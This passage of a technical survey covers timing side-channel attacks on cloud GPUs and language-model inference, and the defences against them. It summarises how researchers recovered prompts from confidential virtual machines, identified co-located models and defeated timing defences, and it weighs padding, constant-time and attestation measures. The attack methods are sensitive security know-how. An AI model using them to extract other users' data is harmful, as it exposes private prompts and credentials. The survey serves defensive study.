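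Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs close to their users, is a more recent case. It runs programs from thousands of customers in a single process to save time and memory. This exposes them to Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit how processors guess which instructions will be needed and run them early. A wrong guess can leave traces in the cache that reveal another customer's data. Cloudflare had frozen the clock that programs could read, limited how long they could run, and installed a detector that moved suspicious programs into separate processes. An earlier attack had leaked only two bits a minute.

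In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), whose team included Cloudflare staff, got past all three protections. They obtained the time from another computer over the network, kept one run going for more than 20 hours, and avoided the detector. On the live service, their attack stole a login token from another program with 99.16% accuracy at up to 12 bits per second, 360 times the earlier speed. The victim's program again belonged to the researchers. Cloudflare has since added stronger barriers between customers.

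Cloudflare's detector relied on every attack being too slow to steal anything useful before the detector reacted, but that assumption was based on the speed of one earlier attack. Neither this case nor the Cloud Run case involved a GPU or an AI model, so they don't show that GPU attacks will improve as much. They do show that it is risky to design a defence around the best score published so far.

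Attackers can also improve a weak signal by repeating a measurement. If the errors are independent, averaging *n* measurements reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*, so 100 measurements reduce it tenfold. Song and colleagues' workstation attack depended on repeated measurements because the victim's activity delayed each read too little to detect in a single one. Taking the median over half a second revealed the activity.

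Repeated guesses help in a similar way. An attacker who is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question would be right about 90% of the time by taking the majority answer from nine independent tries. In the base-rate example, a single alarm for a one-in-1,000 target was right only 8.6% of the time, but two independent alarms in a row would be right about 90% of the time.

Both calculations apply only if the victim repeats the same activity. An attacker gets many chances to identify a model that a company runs all day, but may get only one chance to detect a sensitive question from a person. More recordings also won't help if the classifier consistently confuses the target with another model that has nearly the same timing.

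Some attackers also start with more knowledge than is assumed in the open-world criticism. Shao and colleagues note that Airbnb has disclosed which open-source projects it uses and that Netflix has published an internal tool. A company that names its model in its documentation removes most of the attacker's uncertainty. An attacker who has also found that company's machine is no longer searching for one target among 1,000, so a closed-world test may be a fair model of the task.

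The lack of known attacks should not reassure operators much. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in its service, but the researchers' own attack had evaded its detector, so a careful criminal's might have too. An attacker who only times their own program doesn't have to change anything in the victim's files or logs, which leaves the victim little to find. The attacker's search for the right machine is probably easier to notice, since it can involve launching copies of the program on hundreds of machines at once, but only the cloud company can see that pattern.

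### How to read a reported rate

The table applies these points to five results.

| Result | What it establishes | What it suggests | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues: F1 score of 94.28% for naming one of 20 models | Kernel launches can reveal which of these models runs in another MIG instance of an H100 | A customer who runs a small public model on a quiet GPU may be identifiable | False alarms on other models; accuracy beside busy neighbours |
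| Jin and colleagues: 91% accuracy on 100 websites | A classifier trained in one virtual machine can recognise the same sites in another | Users of virtual desktops on shared GPUs may be at risk | Performance on other sites; the chance of landing on the victim's GPU |
| Song and colleagues: rank correlation of 0.99 for answer length, with requests separable in six of nine runs | A model's activity can affect timing on a different GPU in the same server | Models that write steadily to host memory may leak when requests arrive one at a time | How many customers run models this way; the true success rate within a range of 35% to 88% |
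| Zhao and colleagues: attacker beside at least one copy of the victim every time | Co-location on Cloud Run was cheap when they tested it | Other on-demand services may place customers in predictable ways | Whether similar methods work on GPU servers, or on Cloud Run today |
| Schwarzl and colleagues: 12 bits per second at 99.16% accuracy | A Spectre attack worked on a live commercial service despite its defences | Defences that rely on attacks being slow may not last | Whether attacks on GPUs will speed up as much |

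## Do attestation and confidential computing protect against timing attacks?

Attestation and confidential computing protect only partly against timing attacks. Confidential computing currently keeps other customers off the GPU and turns off some of the tools attackers have used to observe GPUs. It does not hide how long operations take or which parts of memory a program uses, and the machine's operator is well placed to observe both. In a laboratory test, researchers acting as the operator exactly recovered more than half of the prompts sent to a language model running in a confidential virtual machine. Attestation would not have detected the attack, because the virtual machine was genuine and unmodified.

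### How a GPU proves what it is running

Attestation lets a customer check a machine before sending it prompts or model weights. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces the procedure on an H100.

Attestation starts in the factory, where NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. Whenever the GPU starts, it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It also measures that firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. The GPU derives a second key from its secret key and some of these measurements, and uses this second key to sign reports.

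The check runs in the customer's confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the operator cannot read it. A verifier program there first confirms that the GPU's certificates lead back to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a tampered driver could supply a false one, and queries an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the other certificates.

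The verifier then gives the GPU a fresh random number and requests a signed report that includes it, so the operator can't replay an old report. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier compares these hashes with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware version. If any differ, the check fails.

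If everything matches, the customer can send prompts or release the key that decrypts the model's weights. This check normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual requests, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

### What a valid report leaves out

A valid attestation report shows that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware in an approved configuration, but that configuration may still have leaks. For example, checking driver versions would not have protected a customer from the kernel-launch signal on the H100.

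The attestation report also describes only the customer's own GPU. Encrypting memory does not give each customer a separate memory controller, so Song and colleagues' attack from another GPU may still work, although they did not test this. Attacks that use response times or packet sizes should still work, because they observe the service from outside.

An attestation report describes the machine at one moment, and a new customer could start using another GPU in the server a minute later. But the operator can't quietly turn off the GPU's protections after the report. According to *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, a 2023 NVIDIA talk by Delignat-Lavaud and Rogers, the confidential mode cannot change while the GPU is running.

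Customers may also struggle to interpret the attestation evidence. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) notes that attestation's usefulness depends on how well the customer understands what the platform is attesting to. NVIDIA's reference files give many measurements generic numbered names, so a customer may see that a record has changed without knowing what it measures. A check can also fail without an attack. NVIDIA warns that genuine Hopper GPUs can fail attestation with older drivers after a repair that permanently disables faulty memory channels.

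### Settings a customer can refuse

Attestation can still help indirectly, because a customer can refuse a machine whose settings make timing attacks easier. The table compares some settings a customer might want to refuse with the results NVIDIA's verification software returns, as listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*.

| Setting to refuse | Named result in NVIDIA's list |
|---|---|
| Debug mode | Yes: whether debugging is enabled, and whether secure boot is on |
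| Old firmware or driver | Yes: both version numbers, and whether the measurements match the reference values |
| Performance counters enabled | No |
| Sharing through MIG, vGPU or time slicing | No |
| Other customers on the same server | No |

NVIDIA writes that in confidential mode "all performance counters have been disabled to prevent their use in side-channel attacks", so the missing result for performance counters matters less than it seems. Developers who need the counters can use a separate mode called DevTools, which turns the protections off but shows up in the attestation report. A customer who accepts only full confidential mode therefore rules out the counters that Naghibijouybari and colleagues used in 2018.

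Attestation does not name the GPU's sharing mode, so a customer can't directly reject a mode they don't want. One of the 64 hashes might change with the sharing mode, but NVIDIA's list doesn't show which, if any, does. This matters little for now because NVIDIA's supported confidential modes assign whole GPUs. If NVIDIA adds confidential MIG, customers will need a way to check whether they have a whole GPU or a seventh of one.

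These checks also can't reveal what an attacker has installed in their own virtual machine, such as the old driver in *Leaky DNN*.

### What the chip makers promise

An NVIDIA GPU's confidential mode requires a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines, such as an Intel CPU with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or an AMD CPU with SEV-SNP. A prompt passes through the CPU before it reaches the GPU, so the customer depends on both NVIDIA's and the CPU maker's threat models, which set out the attacks each product is meant to resist.

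*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel's threat model for TDX "excludes microarchitectural side channels", which are signals from shared parts of the processor, such as caches. Intel leaves it to software developers to deal with them. AMD excludes "hypervisor monitoring of page accesses and page-fault rates", according to the same paper. The hypervisor is the operator's software for running virtual machines. By watching page accesses, it can learn which blocks of memory a program uses and in what order.

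Intel has nevertheless made some of these attacks harder. TDX prevents the operator from editing a virtual machine's page tables directly, and it is designed to stop the operator from pausing the machine after every instruction. Researchers bypassed the second protection, Intel replaced it, and other researchers bypassed the replacement. The latest attack takes about 3.7 milliseconds per instruction, which is slow enough for a customer to notice. Intel has announced plans to fix the flaw.

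NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues describe it, assumes that the attacker controls the server's software and can observe or alter traffic between the CPU and GPU. It excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that NVIDIA also restricts precise timers on the GPU in confidential mode to hinder timing attacks. Asad and Grunseid were still able to use another GPU timer for their measurements. The restriction applies only to programs on the GPU, so an operator can still time events from the CPU.

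### Why the operator can time more than a neighbour

The operator, unlike a neighbouring customer, already controls the machine the victim runs on. It can keep other customers off that machine to reduce noise, decide when the victim's virtual machine runs, and manage the memory the virtual machine uses. It also controls the route data takes between the CPU and the GPU.

Confidential computing encrypts most of what travels along that route but leaves some information visible. Gu, Valdez and colleagues examined the memory that the CPU and GPU use to exchange management commands and found that the contents of the commands were encrypted, but most of the accompanying details were in plain text. An operator could use these details to track when the driver sends commands and when the GPU completes them. The operator could also watch the GPU erase memory that the customer has finished with, because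 those commands are signed but not encrypted.

Researchers found a possible timing channel in memory transfers between the driver and the GPU's management processor. They recorded 4,394 of these transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took much longer, so an operator could tell small transfers from large ones by their duration. The researchers recommend making all such transfers take the same time or adding random delays. They didn't try to infer anything about a model or a prompt, so the practical value of this signal is unknown.

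Kernel launches could reveal more, because each one normally requires the CPU to send the GPU an encrypted command, and encryption doesn't hide when a command is sent. An operator might therefore be able to record the timing of launches, which was enough to identify language models across MIG partitions. Gu, Valdez and colleagues could not determine how well NVIDIA protects this traffic, because the software that handles it is closed-source. A direct test would be to record the encrypted traffic of a confidential GPU while it runs different models, and check whether a classifier can distinguish the models.

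In confidential mode, NVIDIA closes off most of the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that hold its settings and status. The researchers read every address in the H100's 16-megabyte control space from the operator's side. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) in confidential mode. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of the registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining ones reveal anything useful.

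### Recovering prompts from a confidential virtual machine

Hornetz and colleagues showed that an operator can work out the text of a prompt without touching the GPU. Their attack targets tokenisation, the step in which a program splits a prompt into tokens and looks up each token's number in a table. The table is in ordinary memory, and the program goes to a particular place in it for each piece of text. An observer who knows the table and sees which places the program visits can work out the text.

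TDX encrypts that memory, but the operator still helps manage it. Intel lets the operator make a block of memory temporarily unavailable, which is necessary for tasks such as moving a virtual machine to another server. If the virtual machine tries to use an unavailable block, the virtual machine pauses and the operator receives a notification. The researchers repeatedly blocked and unblocked parts of the token table to get an ordered list of the blocks the program used.

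Each block holds many tokens, so the researchers also used the CPU's cache to find out which part of the block the program had read. One method times an access to the encrypted location, which takes longer if the virtual machine has recently used it. Another needs no clock and relies on a processor feature that cancels a group of operations when they conflict with cached data. In a standard test on encryption software, the clock-free method had a 100% success rate with one-twentieth of the observations that the timing method needed to reach 99.4%. Making the operator's clock less precise would therefore not stop this attack.

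The victim was llama.cpp, a program for running open models, with the one-billion-parameter version of either Llama 3.2 or Gemma 3. The researchers first sent about 4,000 prompts of their own to find the token table in the virtual machine's memory. This took roughly six hours for Llama 3.2, but the result stayed valid until the program restarted. After finding the table, they needed to observe each of the victim's prompts only once.

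They tested 500 questions from a public dataset and used another language model to extract the prompt from the recovered fragments. They measured similarity as

1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

The average was 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. The attack recovered 287 of the 500 prompts perfectly with Llama and 316 with Gemma.

A second test used 500 invented personal profiles as prompts. The attack recovered complete credit card details from 79.2% of them with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma, and US Social Security numbers from 90.8% with Llama and 99.8% with Gemma. No co-tenant attack described so far has recovered any prompt text.

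The test conditions favoured the attacker, because the virtual machine had one processor core and the scores assume that the attacker had already located the token table. A busy service might tokenise several prompts at once on different cores, and the tests don't show how well the attack could separate them. The models ran entirely on the CPU, but the researchers argue that the attack would work equally well with the model on a GPU, because tokenisation normally happens on the CPU anyway. That seems likely, but is worth confirming on a server with a confidential GPU.

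A user would probably not notice the attack, because tokenising a prompt under observation took 62 milliseconds on average with Llama and 346 with Gemma.

Hornetz and colleagues recommend replacing the token table with one whose pattern of memory accesses looks the same for every token. Their version made lookups 53 to 369 times slower, but each still took only microseconds, far less time than the model needs to answer a short prompt. They also suggest that Intel let customers disable the blocking feature when they don't need it, and change the cache so that the operator's accesses no longer conflict with the customer's. Customers could also monitor their virtual machines for unusual numbers of page faults. The researchers notified Intel and several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in November 2025.

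### Joining the CPU's report to the GPU's

A customer with a confidential GPU has to check two attestation reports. Intel describes separate verifiers for them, its own for the CPU and NVIDIA's for the GPU. The customer also has to know that both reports come from the same system. Otherwise, an operator might pair a genuine confidential virtual machine with a report from a GPU in another system.

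In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS describes trying to join the CPU and GPU reports on Google Cloud, using Intel TDX and an H100. Intel's combined check did not work there, so CENSUS built its own. Its server created a new certificate and included the certificate's hash in the CPU's signed report. The client checked that report, then requested the GPU's result over a connection secured with the same certificate. The client could therefore be confident that the virtual machine it had just checked was supplying the GPU's result.

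This approach works only if the virtual machine's software can be trusted. CENSUS found that the GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself. A tampered driver could interfere with the encryption between CPU and GPU, so the customer has to verify the driver through the CPU's report or by checking the virtual machine's disk. NVIDIA's list of results includes the driver version, but that is not enough to verify the driver.

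Google provided a tool for checking the measurement of the virtual machine's start-up firmware, but not the firmware's source code. Outsiders also could not rebuild Intel's TDX software and confirm that it produced the expected hash. Customers could check that the code was the approved version, but they had to trust Google and Intel about what the code did.

When CENSUS installed a newer driver than NVIDIA's deployment guide specified, the virtual machine crashed. The study used early-access machines in April 2025, and cloud companies may have fixed some of these problems since. NVIDIA now describes a service that checks the CPU's and GPU's evidence together.

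Physical attacks can compromise attestation signatures. TEE.fail (2025) recovered attestation keys by attaching a device to the connection between a server's processor and its memory and recording the traffic. Someone with such a key could sign a report that describes a protected machine while running an unprotected one, then read the prompts directly without a timing attack. A valid signature proves only that the signer had the key, so the customer still has to trust whoever can physically reach the server, or wait for the chip maker to discover the theft and revoke the key.

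### What confidential mode costs

Most of the slowdown comes from communication. Data must be encrypted and decrypted when it moves between the CPU and GPU or, on Blackwell, between GPUs. Calculations inside the GPU run at nearly full speed. On one B200, a Blackwell GPU, Asad and Grunseid found that launching a kernel took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 normally.

These delays add up when a model launches many kernels for each token. In a synthetic test with about 181 launches per decode step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long. When the researchers combined the launches into a single command, the step took only 1.04 times as long. Combining launches might also hinder timing attacks, as merging kernels would, but the researchers did not test that.

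*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured the performance loss from confidential computing on Google Cloud. It reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated relative to the slower, confidential result. The table instead gives every loss relative to normal operation.

| Hardware | Workload | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
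| One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, mostly decode | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, mostly decode | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training in-house models of about 40 billion parameters | 10% to 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
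| Blackwell Ultra server (HGX B300) | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | 1.0% to 7.5% | NVIDIA |

The lower figures for Blackwell may not be due to the newer hardware, because the models and software also differed. Asad and Grunseid found losses of 30% to 40% on the same B200s with poorly suited software settings or with long prompts and short answers. They work for Confidential.ai, and NVIDIA tested its own product, so both had an interest in reporting small losses. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but throughput reached that level in only two of the 14 settings it tested, and the median loss was 3.5%.

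Users may notice the delay before an answer more than the lost throughput. On the H100, the average time to first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and 27.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen also reached maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 in normal mode. Wang and colleagues suggest planning for 15% to 25% more capacity on similar single-H100 systems, then testing with the real workload.

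## Can inference be made to take the same time whatever the secret?

Confidential computing leaves timing visible, so keeping a secret from someone who can measure it requires making the timing independent of the secret. Programmers have written encryption software this way for about twenty years. A neural network with inputs and outputs of fixed size already comes close to this. A language model does more work for a longer answer, and hiding that difference means doing extra work for every short one. In 2020, researchers hid the timing of GPU commands from a cloud operator with modest overhead for training. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent for language models, and existing defences each hide only part of what timing reveals.

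### Constant-time design in cryptography

Code is constant-time if its timing doesn't depend on the secret, though its running time may still vary for other reasons. A program that checks a four-digit PIN and stops at the first wrong digit isn't constant-time, because it takes longer when more of the early digits are right. An attacker who can time it needs at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000. A constant-time version compares all four digits every time.

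Brumley (2026) surveys constant-time programming in *SoK* and describes the rules that cryptographers had settled on by 2006. Code must not use a secret to decide which instructions run next. It must not use a secret to choose a memory address, because data loads faster when it is in the cache. It also must not pass a secret to an instruction whose duration depends on its inputs, such as integer division on Intel processors.

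Attackers have eventually exploited every attempt to relax these rules. Intel, for example, once recommended code that used secrets to choose addresses within a single cache line, the small block of memory that a cache loads at once. The CacheBleed attack recovered an encryption key from such code. Even when source code follows the rules, the compiled program may not. A 2015 Microsoft compiler turned a constant-time multiplication into one that skipped steps for some secret values.

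Brumley also found a leak in how two widely used encryption libraries load private keys. Both libraries accept keys of varying length. Varying lengths are a much bigger problem for language models, which have to accept prompts and write answers of almost any length.

### Why matrix multiplication comes close

Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix always takes *m* × *k* × *n* multiplications, and an ordinary GPU program does them in the same order and reads the same addresses each time. An image classifier built from such steps therefore follows most of the constant-time rules without being designed to, provided every image is the same size.

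The same operations can still take different times, because different numbers use different amounts of power. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse found that changing the values in a matrix, but not its shape, can notably change a GPU's power use. A GPU that reaches its power or temperature limit slows its clock. Ujeniya reports on a University of Erlangen–Nuremberg blog that, for this reason, a GPU multiplied matrices of random numbers more slowly than matrices filled with one constant. Two real prompts would probably differ much less, but the effect isn't safe to ignore, because *Hot Pixels* (2023) cites attacks that used it to extract keys from constant-time encryption code on Intel CPUs. An operator could reduce the effect by fixing the GPU's clock well below its maximum, though inference would be slower.

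### Where language models depart from the rules

Most of the larger timing differences come from features that save work.

| Feature | Why the time changes | What an observer might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Prefill has more tokens to process | The rough size of the prompt |
| Answer length | Each extra token needs another decode step | Whether the model refused; the kind of task |
| Early exit | Some networks skip their later layers once they are confident | How easy the input was |
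| Skipped zeros | Some hardware and software omits multiplications by zero | Something about the input's content |
| Expert selection | Each token uses only a few of the model's sub-networks | Which tokens the prompt or answer contains |
| Speculative decoding | The large model accepts more drafted tokens when text is predictable | The topic or language |
| Cache hits | The server reuses stored results | Whether someone sent the same text before |

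The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein warned programmers about this two decades ago, in a line that Brumley quotes: "Skipping an operation is faster than doing it." A provider can remove most of these timing differences by turning off the feature that causes them, but then has to do the work the feature was saving. It can't remove differences caused by answer length this way.

Language models also access memory at addresses that depend on secret text, which constant-time code must not do. Hornetz and colleagues recovered prompts by observing which parts of a token table the program used. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes a similar attack on the table that turns a model's output back into text.

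### Telekine's attack on encrypted images

Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) built *Telekine*, the first worked-out defence of this kind for cloud GPUs. They began by showing what a cloud operator could learn without it. The victim ran ResNet50, an image-recognition network, on encrypted pictures from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The operator could not see the pictures but could see when each GPU kernel finished. The operator trained a classifier on kernel times from its own images, then used it to try to identify the category of the victim's images.

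| Possible categories | Attacker's accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 50% |
| 3 | 55% | 33% |
| 4 | 42% | 25% |
| 30 | Over 6% | 3.3% |

The total time for an image did not predict its category well, so the useful information was in the times of individual kernels. Hunt and colleagues suspect that the GPUs handled multiplication by zero faster. When they set all the network's weights to zero, so that every multiplication involved a zero, the attack did little better than guessing. They used AMD GPUs, and the attack was much weaker in preliminary tests on NVIDIA GPUs.

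Processing images in batches didn't necessarily protect them. With four possible categories and batches of 32 images, the attack was right 65.4% of the time when every image in the batch came from the same category, and 33.0% of the time when only 40% of them did. A busy service that mixes requests from many users would probably be closer to the second case, but a hospital that sends a batch of similar scans might be closer to the first.

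### How Telekine hides the timing

Telekine runs the customer's application and the software that controls the GPU on the customer's own computer. That computer sends encrypted commands through the cloud machine to a GPU with protected memory. The cloud operator could still see when each command passed, so Telekine also controls the size and timing of the messages.

Telekine converts all of the application's requests into kernel launches and data copies. Every launch message is 320 bytes long, and every copy in the machine-learning tests was one megabyte. Telekine sent 512 launches every 15 milliseconds and one copy in each direction every 30 milliseconds. When the application had nothing to send, Telekine sent launches that did nothing and copies of meaningless data.

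A GPU program normally copies a result back when the kernel that produces it finishes, which reveals how long the kernel took. Telekine instead copies the results area back at every scheduled time, whether or not the result is ready, so the operator sees the same traffic throughout. The GPU adds a tag when it has finished, and the customer's computer discards each copy until it finds one with the right tag. For this to work, the GPU must also stop signalling when kernels finish and must accept new commands at a steady rate.

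Training three image-recognition networks took 10% to 22% longer with Telekine than on an unprotected local GPU when the network round trip to the cloud machine took 10 milliseconds. With a 50-millisecond round trip, training took 30% to 109% longer. The slowdown for inference depended mainly on batch size, as these times for ResNet show.

| Images per batch | Unprotected | Telekine | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
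| 1 | 20 ms | 273 ms | 13.7 times |
| 8 | 42 ms | 270 ms | 6.4 times |
| 64 | 233 ms | 389 ms | 1.7 times |
| 256 | 988 ms | 1,195 ms | 1.2 times |

Each of these exchanges adds a nearly fixed delay, which matters less when the GPU has more work to do. A language model answering one person is close to the worst case. Over a real connection between Austin and Dallas, Telekine added 180 milliseconds to the time taken to process a single image. If every output token needed a similar exchange, a 100-token answer would take an extra 18 seconds. Keeping the whole decoding loop on the GPU would avoid most of that delay.

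Telekine also leaves customers to disguise the total running time themselves. That was reasonable for image recognition, where total time revealed little, but the total time of a language model's answer reveals its length. The design assumes that no other customer can observe the GPU from inside, so it doesn't protect against the co-tenant attacks on shared GPUs. Hunt and colleagues had no GPU with the protections they needed, so they had to simulate its encryption overhead. Confidential GPUs now exist, but the operator of an H100 can still track when the GPU completes management commands.

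Six years later, Forough and colleagues still described leaks from KV-cache access and speculative decoding as an open problem for confidential hardware. In most later work on language models, researchers have tried to hide one secret at a time.

### Rounding up the length of an answer

Answer length is hard to hide because each token takes about the same time to produce. *Time Will Tell* (2024) reports correlations of at least 0.987 between the number of tokens and generation time for four models on a local machine. For GPT-4o, accessed over the internet, the correlation was only 0.370. In a small test of 20 prompts on Gemma 3 1B, Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that generation time grew linearly with the number of tokens.

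Suppose a model's answers can be from 1 to 1,024 tokens long. An observer who learns the exact length gains up to 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,024). If the service rounds every answer up to one of four sizes, the observer gains at most 2 bits.

| Lengths the observer can see | Most information per answer | Work for a 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every length from 1 to 1,024 | 10 bits | 100 tokens |
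| 256, 512, 768 or 1,024 | 2 bits | 256 tokens |
| Always 1,024 | None | 1,024 tokens |

The average amount of extra work depends on how long the answers are. Rounding each answer up to one of four sizes would add about 25% to the work if all lengths were equally common, but 156% if every answer were 100 tokens long.

Even a two-bit leak can reveal a secret. If a model refuses in 30 tokens and otherwise answers in 300, a refusal rounds up to 256 and an answer to 512, so the observer can always tell them apart. If ordinary answers took 200 tokens, both would round up to 256 and the refusal would be hidden. A provider therefore has to choose the sizes to suit the particular secret it wants to protect.

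The amount of extra computation also depends on what the attacker can observe. If a co-tenant can time the hardware, the model has to keep generating tokens that nobody will read. A remote observer sees only when the answer arrives, so the service can hold back a finished answer and use the GPU for someone else in the meantime. If the service streams its answers, it must also send them at a steady rate. McDonald and Bar Or preferred to inject fake packets because constant timing would slow the text down for users.

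*Time Will Tell* estimates how much time padding would add for translation models, whose output length can reveal the target language. Making every translation take as long as the longest expected one would add 93% on average for a model called Tower, which needs about twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages. For two models with more even token counts, it would add about 13%.

Asking the model to write answers of equal length would add less overhead, but it doesn't work reliably. In another test, the attacker used the length of a model's explanation to guess which of two labels the model had given a text. The researchers chose three tasks that leaked badly and told the models to write 60-word explanations. The attack's success rate fell from 88.2% to 61.9% on GPT-4o but rose slightly, from 79.3% to 80.3%, on Gemma 2.

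### Why random delay only raises the attacker's cost

Adding a random delay to each response seems simpler than making all responses take the same time, but an attacker who can repeat a measurement can average the randomness away. With noise of *σ* in each measurement, the average of *n* has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*, so detecting a difference *d* at two standard errors takes:

*n* = (2*σ*/*d*)²

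For a difference of 5 milliseconds and random noise of 50 milliseconds, *n* is (2 × 50 / 5)², or 400 measurements, if the attacker already knows the normal response time. An attacker who has to measure both cases needs about 800 of each. Doubling the noise quadruples these numbers, so random delay can make an attack slow or expensive, but it doesn't remove the difference.

Random delay is also an inefficient way to hide a small difference. A delay chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 173 milliseconds has a standard deviation of about 50 milliseconds and makes users wait an extra 87 milliseconds on average. If the faster response is always exactly 5 milliseconds quicker, delaying it by 5 milliseconds hides the difference.

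With that evenly spread delay and no other noise, the fastest of 100 responses would typically be within 2 milliseconds of the undelayed time. An attacker could therefore compare the fastest responses instead of the averages, and might find the difference with far fewer than 400 measurements.

In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang tested two ways of delaying responses to hide cache hits. Without a defence, an attacker's AUC for detecting a hit rose from 0.807 with 10 repeated measurements to 0.962 with 20. Random delays chosen to imitate real cache misses left an AUC of 0.67. Holding every response until at least the time by which about 97% of cache misses would have been answered reduced the AUC to 0.53, close to chance, but added more delay.

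Delaying every response to a sensitive prompt would undo much of the benefit of caching. In one test, it raised the typical time to first token from 149 to 417 milliseconds. Mirage therefore delays responses only when a customer tries several different continuations of the same sensitive opening, as an attacker guessing a prompt would. It delays the whole stream by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens don't change. On a 14-billion-parameter model, this defense cut one attack's success rate at recovering the next token from 92.4% to 0.2%.

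By default, however, Mirage doesn't delay the first continuation a customer tries, so someone who already has a contract can use that one attempt to check whether another customer has sent it. Mirage can delay the first attempt too, but then every honest user of that sensitive opening would also wait.

Randomising memory addresses has the same weakness as random delay. *Detokenization Leaks* suggests shuffling the table that turns tokens into text, which would make an attacker's earlier measurements useless. But the attacker could measure the table again after each shuffle.

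### Keeping memory use constant

Song and colleagues' attack from another GPU depends on how many different pages of host memory the victim writes to. They tested a defence called footprint flattening. A victim that would write to a small region also touches extra memory, so the total stays the same. The only secret in the test was whether the region was small or large.

An attacker may adapt to a defence like this, so Song and colleagues let theirs retrain on measurements taken while the defence was running.

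| Padding | Attacker's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
| 64 MiB | 0.70 |
| 256 MiB | 0.47 |
| Two identical workloads, as a control | 0.49 |

With 256 mebibytes of padding, the attacker did no better than on the identical workloads. Each condition had only about 33 trials, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.56 does not rule out a small remaining leak.

The victim has to keep 256 mebibytes of memory in use and write to it, which takes up bandwidth. Song and colleagues did not measure how much this would slow a real model or how much energy it would use, and they don't claim that the overhead is small.

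Flattening also leaves the write speed visible, and may make it easier to see. In the tests, each extra gigabyte per second of writes lengthened the attacker's reads by about 0.9 nanoseconds when the victim used 8 mebibytes, but by 3.8 nanoseconds when it used 128 mebibytes. The tests did not include a language model. The attack on answer lengths measures how long the model keeps writing, so hiding the length would require the victim to keep writing at the same rate after the answer had finished.

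### Hiding which experts a model uses

A mixture-of-experts model selects sub-networks, or experts, based on the text, and *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes an attack that recovers tokens from those selections.

Researchers have observed these choices through timing on CPUs. *MoEcho* (2025) describes an attacker who pushes part of every expert out of memory, waits for the model to produce a token, then times how long each part takes to load. On a DeepSeek model with 64 experts, six loaded quickly, the same number the model uses for each token. Kalyanapu and colleagues told two experts apart with 100% accuracy when one had at least eight more layers than the other. Making all experts the same size would weaken the signal Kalyanapu and colleagues used, but it wouldn't stop an attack like MoEcho's, which detects each expert separately.

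Running every expert for every token would completely hide the choice of experts. The DeepSeek model would have to run 64 experts per token instead of six, almost 11 times as much expert computation.

*CipherGenome* (2026) reports options with less overhead for a model that analyses encrypted DNA data. The program that coordinates the work needs the number of tokens going to each expert. A simple classifier using only those counts picked the correct group of organisms for a sequence, out of 16 groups, 54.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

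| Padding | Classifier's accuracy | Computing slots or cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 1 |
| One padded count for each layer | 8.9% | 1.38 times the slots |
| Counts that don't depend on the input | No signal | 2.71 times the cost |

The middle option removes most of the leak with much less overhead than removing all of it. The padding might work even better against an attacker who relied on timing, because that attacker would have to estimate the counts, while the classifier saw them exactly. But the experiment used sequences of 1,024 tokens, and without padding, the leak grew with sequence length. A chatbot would also route its tokens differently from a DNA model, so its overhead could be quite different.

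In *SecMoE* (2026), the server uses an encrypted instruction to select and run a single expert without learning which one it ran. This avoids running every expert, but computing on encrypted data is generally far slower than ordinary inference.

Simpler defenses include adding random noise to the choice of experts or regularly changing which expert does which job. *Expert Selections* lists both but leaves the study of their drawbacks to future work. Noise could also make the model's answers worse, because some tokens would go to less suitable experts.

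### Full protection or partial measures

The partial measures protect different secrets from different observers.

| Measure | What it can hide | From whom | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding up answer lengths | The exact length, and refusals if they round to the same size as answers | Anyone who times whole answers | The rounded size; cache hits |
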